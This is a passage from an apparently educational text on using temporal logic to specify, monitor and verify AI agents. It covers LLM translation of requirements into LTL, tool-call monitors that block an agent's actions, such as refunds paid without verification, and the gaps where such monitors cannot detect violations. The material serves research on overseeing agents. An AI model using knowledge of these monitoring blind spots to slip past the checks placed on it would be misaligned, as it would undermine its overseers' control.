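| NL2TL | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 14.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five examples | 15.4% |
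| NeuroNL2LTL | 27.8% |

The language models failed mainly because they used propositions that didn't match the list or didn't exist. Malformed formulas accounted for a minority of GPT-4o's failures, since 78 per cent of its formulas were well formed when it was given five examples. Lang2LTL failed because it produced formulas suited to simple sequences of navigation goals and couldn't represent the nested requirements in this benchmark. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both date from 2024, so the table is better evidence of where translation goes wrong than of how often current models fail.

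Writing a description of a whole system is harder still. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) tested 30 language models on TLA+, a specification language based on a temporal logic of actions. At best, 26.6 per cent of the outputs were syntactically correct and 8.6 per cent semantically correct. All the successes came from one method, progressive prompting. The five proprietary models received only prompts with a few worked examples, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done with progressive prompting. Larger models weren't always better, as an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 beat the 70-billion version under every prompting method.

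A formula equivalent to the reference may still differ from what the user meant, because the reference is one reading of an ambiguous sentence. Greenman and colleagues wrote that a blue light "will turn on" to mean F blue, which is true even if the light is already on. Some participants wrote ¬blue ∧ F blue, which requires the light to be off at the start. The researchers classified this as a reasonable variant, but a benchmark with only one reference would count it as an error.

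"The robot can always get back to the Dock" is even more ambiguous, because it has the three readings that Baral and Zhao's languages express with different formulas. A translator that outputs only LTL might produce GF dock, which requires the robot to keep returning. An owner who wants the robot to wait in the Store until she recalls it would then get the wrong plan. LTL benchmarks can't measure whether a translator outputs the right one of the branching readings.

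*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tries to help users without training in logic check the translated formula. It prompts the language model to explain which part of the sentence each part of the formula represents, and discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines. These aids may expose a missing condition. But English text did not help participants in the 2023 experiment find the losing plans, so a clear explanation does not replace a search for bad executions.

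LIMP, a system for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, lets users inspect both the formula and a map of the objects it refers to. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains that LIMP builds its plan from the formula instead of checking a finished plan afterwards. The plan is therefore correct as long as LIMP has translated the instruction correctly, linked its words to the right objects and modelled the robot's actions accurately. If LIMP has linked "the back room" to the wrong door, the robot will go through that door even though its plan satisfies the formula.

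### Checking an agent's actions as it runs

A language-model agent chooses its own actions instead of having a planner like LIMP's choose them, and it usually acts by calling tools such as a search engine, a payment system or a file manager. A developer can put a monitor between the agent and its tools to check each call against a temporal formula before the call takes effect.

Suppose a customer-service agent must verify a customer's identity before paying a refund. With the past operator O ("once"), the requirement is G(refund → O verified). The monitor needs one bit of memory, which records whether a verification has succeeded.

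| Requested call | Bit before the call | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| look up order | 0 | allow |
| refund | 0 | block |
| verify customer | 0 | allow, and set the bit to 1 if verification succeeds |
| refund | 1 | allow |

The formula lets the agent verify one customer and refund another. If "switch" is true whenever the agent turns to a different customer, the developer can prevent this with G(refund → (¬switch S verified)). The monitor now resets the bit at each switch.

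A monitor can enforce any requirement of the form G α, where α describes the past and the present, as long as it observes every relevant call and can predict which calls would make α false. It needs no information about the agent's reasons for a call or what the agent would do next. If no permitted call is left, the monitor can end the run. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) formalizes such an ending. Its rules describe each step of an agent's run, including tool inputs and outputs, and one rule ends the run with an error. The paper proves claims about all runs by induction on the number of steps.

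Ending the run keeps G α true, but it may leave a transfer half finished. It also doesn't help enforce requirements that something must happen. No finite number of steps can violate "Every customer eventually gets an answer", so the monitor never finds a call that it should block. If the requirement had a deadline of five steps, the monitor could detect a violation, but to prevent one it would have to send an answer itself. A monitor for AG(told → AX stop) likewise has to replace the agent's next action with "halt".

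No monitor can always tell from the log of an agent's actions alone whether a goal of the form "always possible" is met. Suppose an agent reorganises a company's files, and the owner wants to be able to restore the customer records at any time. The agent copies the records to another server and deletes the originals. If the server keeps its copies, the owner can still restore the records, but if it erases everything overnight, they will be lost. The log is the same in both cases up to the moment of deletion.

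With a model of the domain, the monitor can prevent the loss. For AG EF dock, with EF ranging over the domain, it allows an action only if every possible outcome leaves a route to the Dock. It therefore blocks rush and allows everything else. This check is the strong preimage that planners use, applied to one action at a time. Without the model, a monitor has no basis for treating rush differently from creep until a robot gets stuck.

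If EF ranges over the agent's own plan, a monitor needs more than the model. It must also know what the agent might do in every situation that could arise, and a language model doesn't come with a table of its future actions. A more basic difficulty is that a language model picks each word at random according to probabilities, so unless the developer cuts off unlikely words, every available tool call has some chance of occurring. An agent that almost always idles in the Hall may creep with a probability of one in a trillion per step. That agent still satisfies AG EF store, which was supposed to rule out idling. The owner of such an agent needs a requirement with a minimum probability or a deadline, and CTL* can't express probabilities.

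### Rewards and temporal formulas

Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach an agent to pursue a goal, which blocking bad actions doesn't do. The agent receives numerical rewards and learns to maximise their total. Most algorithms require a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A reward received after t steps is usually multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

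*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective, including Markov rewards and LTL, and orders them by what they can express. It starts from the known fact that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. The delivery robot's task is one of these.

Suppose each creep works with a probability of one in ten, independently of the others. The two-context plan then visits both the Store and the Dock infinitely often with probability one. The owner wants a reward on the four states Dock, Hall, Store and Stuck for which every optimal plan does the same. No such reward exists:

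1. For any Markov reward with discounting in a finite domain, at least one optimal plan always takes the same action in the same state. This is a standard theorem.
2. No plan that always does the same thing in the Hall can keep visiting both places, which is why the robot needed two contexts.
3. Whatever the reward, some optimal plan therefore fails the goal.

A plan that chooses between creeping and returning by coin toss in the Hall meets the goal. But if that plan is optimal, both actions must be equally good there, so always taking one of them is optimal too.

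The owner can solve the problem by adding the plan's context to the state. She then gives the robot a reward of 1 whenever it returns to the Dock in the context "towards Dock", which happens once per round trip. Adding the context is the same step as running an automaton for the goal alongside the domain. The choice of state also matters for programs that infer a reward from a person's behaviour. Many of these assume a Markov reward, so if their states record only the robot's position, they can't recover the owner's goal, however many round trips they observe.

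The new reward still doesn't express "never lose the way back". Suppose rush works 99 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the robot stuck forever. With γ = 0.9, the plan that rushes on every trip has an expected value of 2.06 from the Dock, while the plan that creeps has 0.59. The reward-maximising robot therefore rushes, and completes 99 deliveries on average before it gets stuck.

The owner could add a penalty for getting stuck, but creeping would become the better plan only if the penalty exceeded 57 times the reward for a delivery. If rush failed only once in a thousand attempts, the penalty would have to exceed 585 times that reward. She needs to know the failure rate to choose the penalty, whereas the goal AG EF store excludes rushing at any failure rate.

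In other respects, a reward can express more than a CTL* formula. A formula is either true or false, so it can't rank two plans that both satisfy the goal. A plan that idles for a thousand steps before every creep delivers far less than one that creeps immediately, but both satisfy the shuttle goal. CTL* also doesn't distinguish a one-in-a-million risk of getting stuck from an even chance, though an owner may accept the smaller risk for faster deliveries.

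The two methods can be combined. If a monitor removes the action rush, the robot can maximise its deliveries with the remaining actions, and no choice of reward can make it give up the route home. The guarantee then depends on the monitor's model being correct, while errors in the reward affect only how well the robot does its job within those limits.

### The case for guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues that developers should aim for guarantees of this kind in general, which it calls "guaranteed safe AI". It argues that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and that standards for AI should be at least as strict because AI systems may soon be at least as critical, as people give them more autonomy or use them in dangerous settings. Above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high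 confidence in the system's safety. The paper also claims that suitable research could plausibly deliver such evidence while keeping the systems competitive.

Even if developers should bear the burden of proof, formal proofs may not meet it. Such a proof needs a model of the world and a formula that defines which effects are acceptable, and people can dispute both.

An agent that uses the internet deals with people, and with software that other companies change without notice, so nobody can list everything that may follow from sending an email. The agent's model doesn't have to be exact to prove that something never happens, because the proof still holds if the model includes outcomes that can't occur. But these extra outcomes can make the agent too cautious. If the model allows that any email might cause a disaster, an agent whose goal rules out disasters can't send any.

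This answer doesn't cover "always possible", since an invented outcome may be the only route back. A cautious model would need two lists for each action, one of everything that may happen and one of what definitely can happen. The A in AG EF store would range over the first list and the E over the second. If the owner isn't sure whether someone has welded the storeroom door shut, "creep leads to Store" belongs only on the first list, and the proof of AG EF store fails, as it should. The second list is harder to build than a generous list of dangers because it requires knowing what can actually happen.

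Critics of the formula object that nobody knows how to define "harm" or "what the customer wants" as propositions a program can evaluate. A proof can still be useful without a complete definition. For example, proving that an agent obeys the rule "no refund without verification" prevents one kind of fraud, even though the rule leaves out most human values. But the guarantee covers only the harms that someone thought to write down. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from errors in carrying them out. If she is right, proving that an agent meets its requirements addresses the smaller part of the problem.

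Formal requirements at least give people a fixed text to examine before the agent acts. However, the experiments on reading and validating formulas show that people do this unreliably without help, and the translation results show that they can't yet leave the writing entirely to a language model. Formal requirements are most promising for an agent that has few tools, gets its propositions directly from software records, and is mostly forbidden from making specific calls. A payment system, for example, has a record of whether it has verified a customer, whereas a household robot has no such record of whether it has frightened a child.
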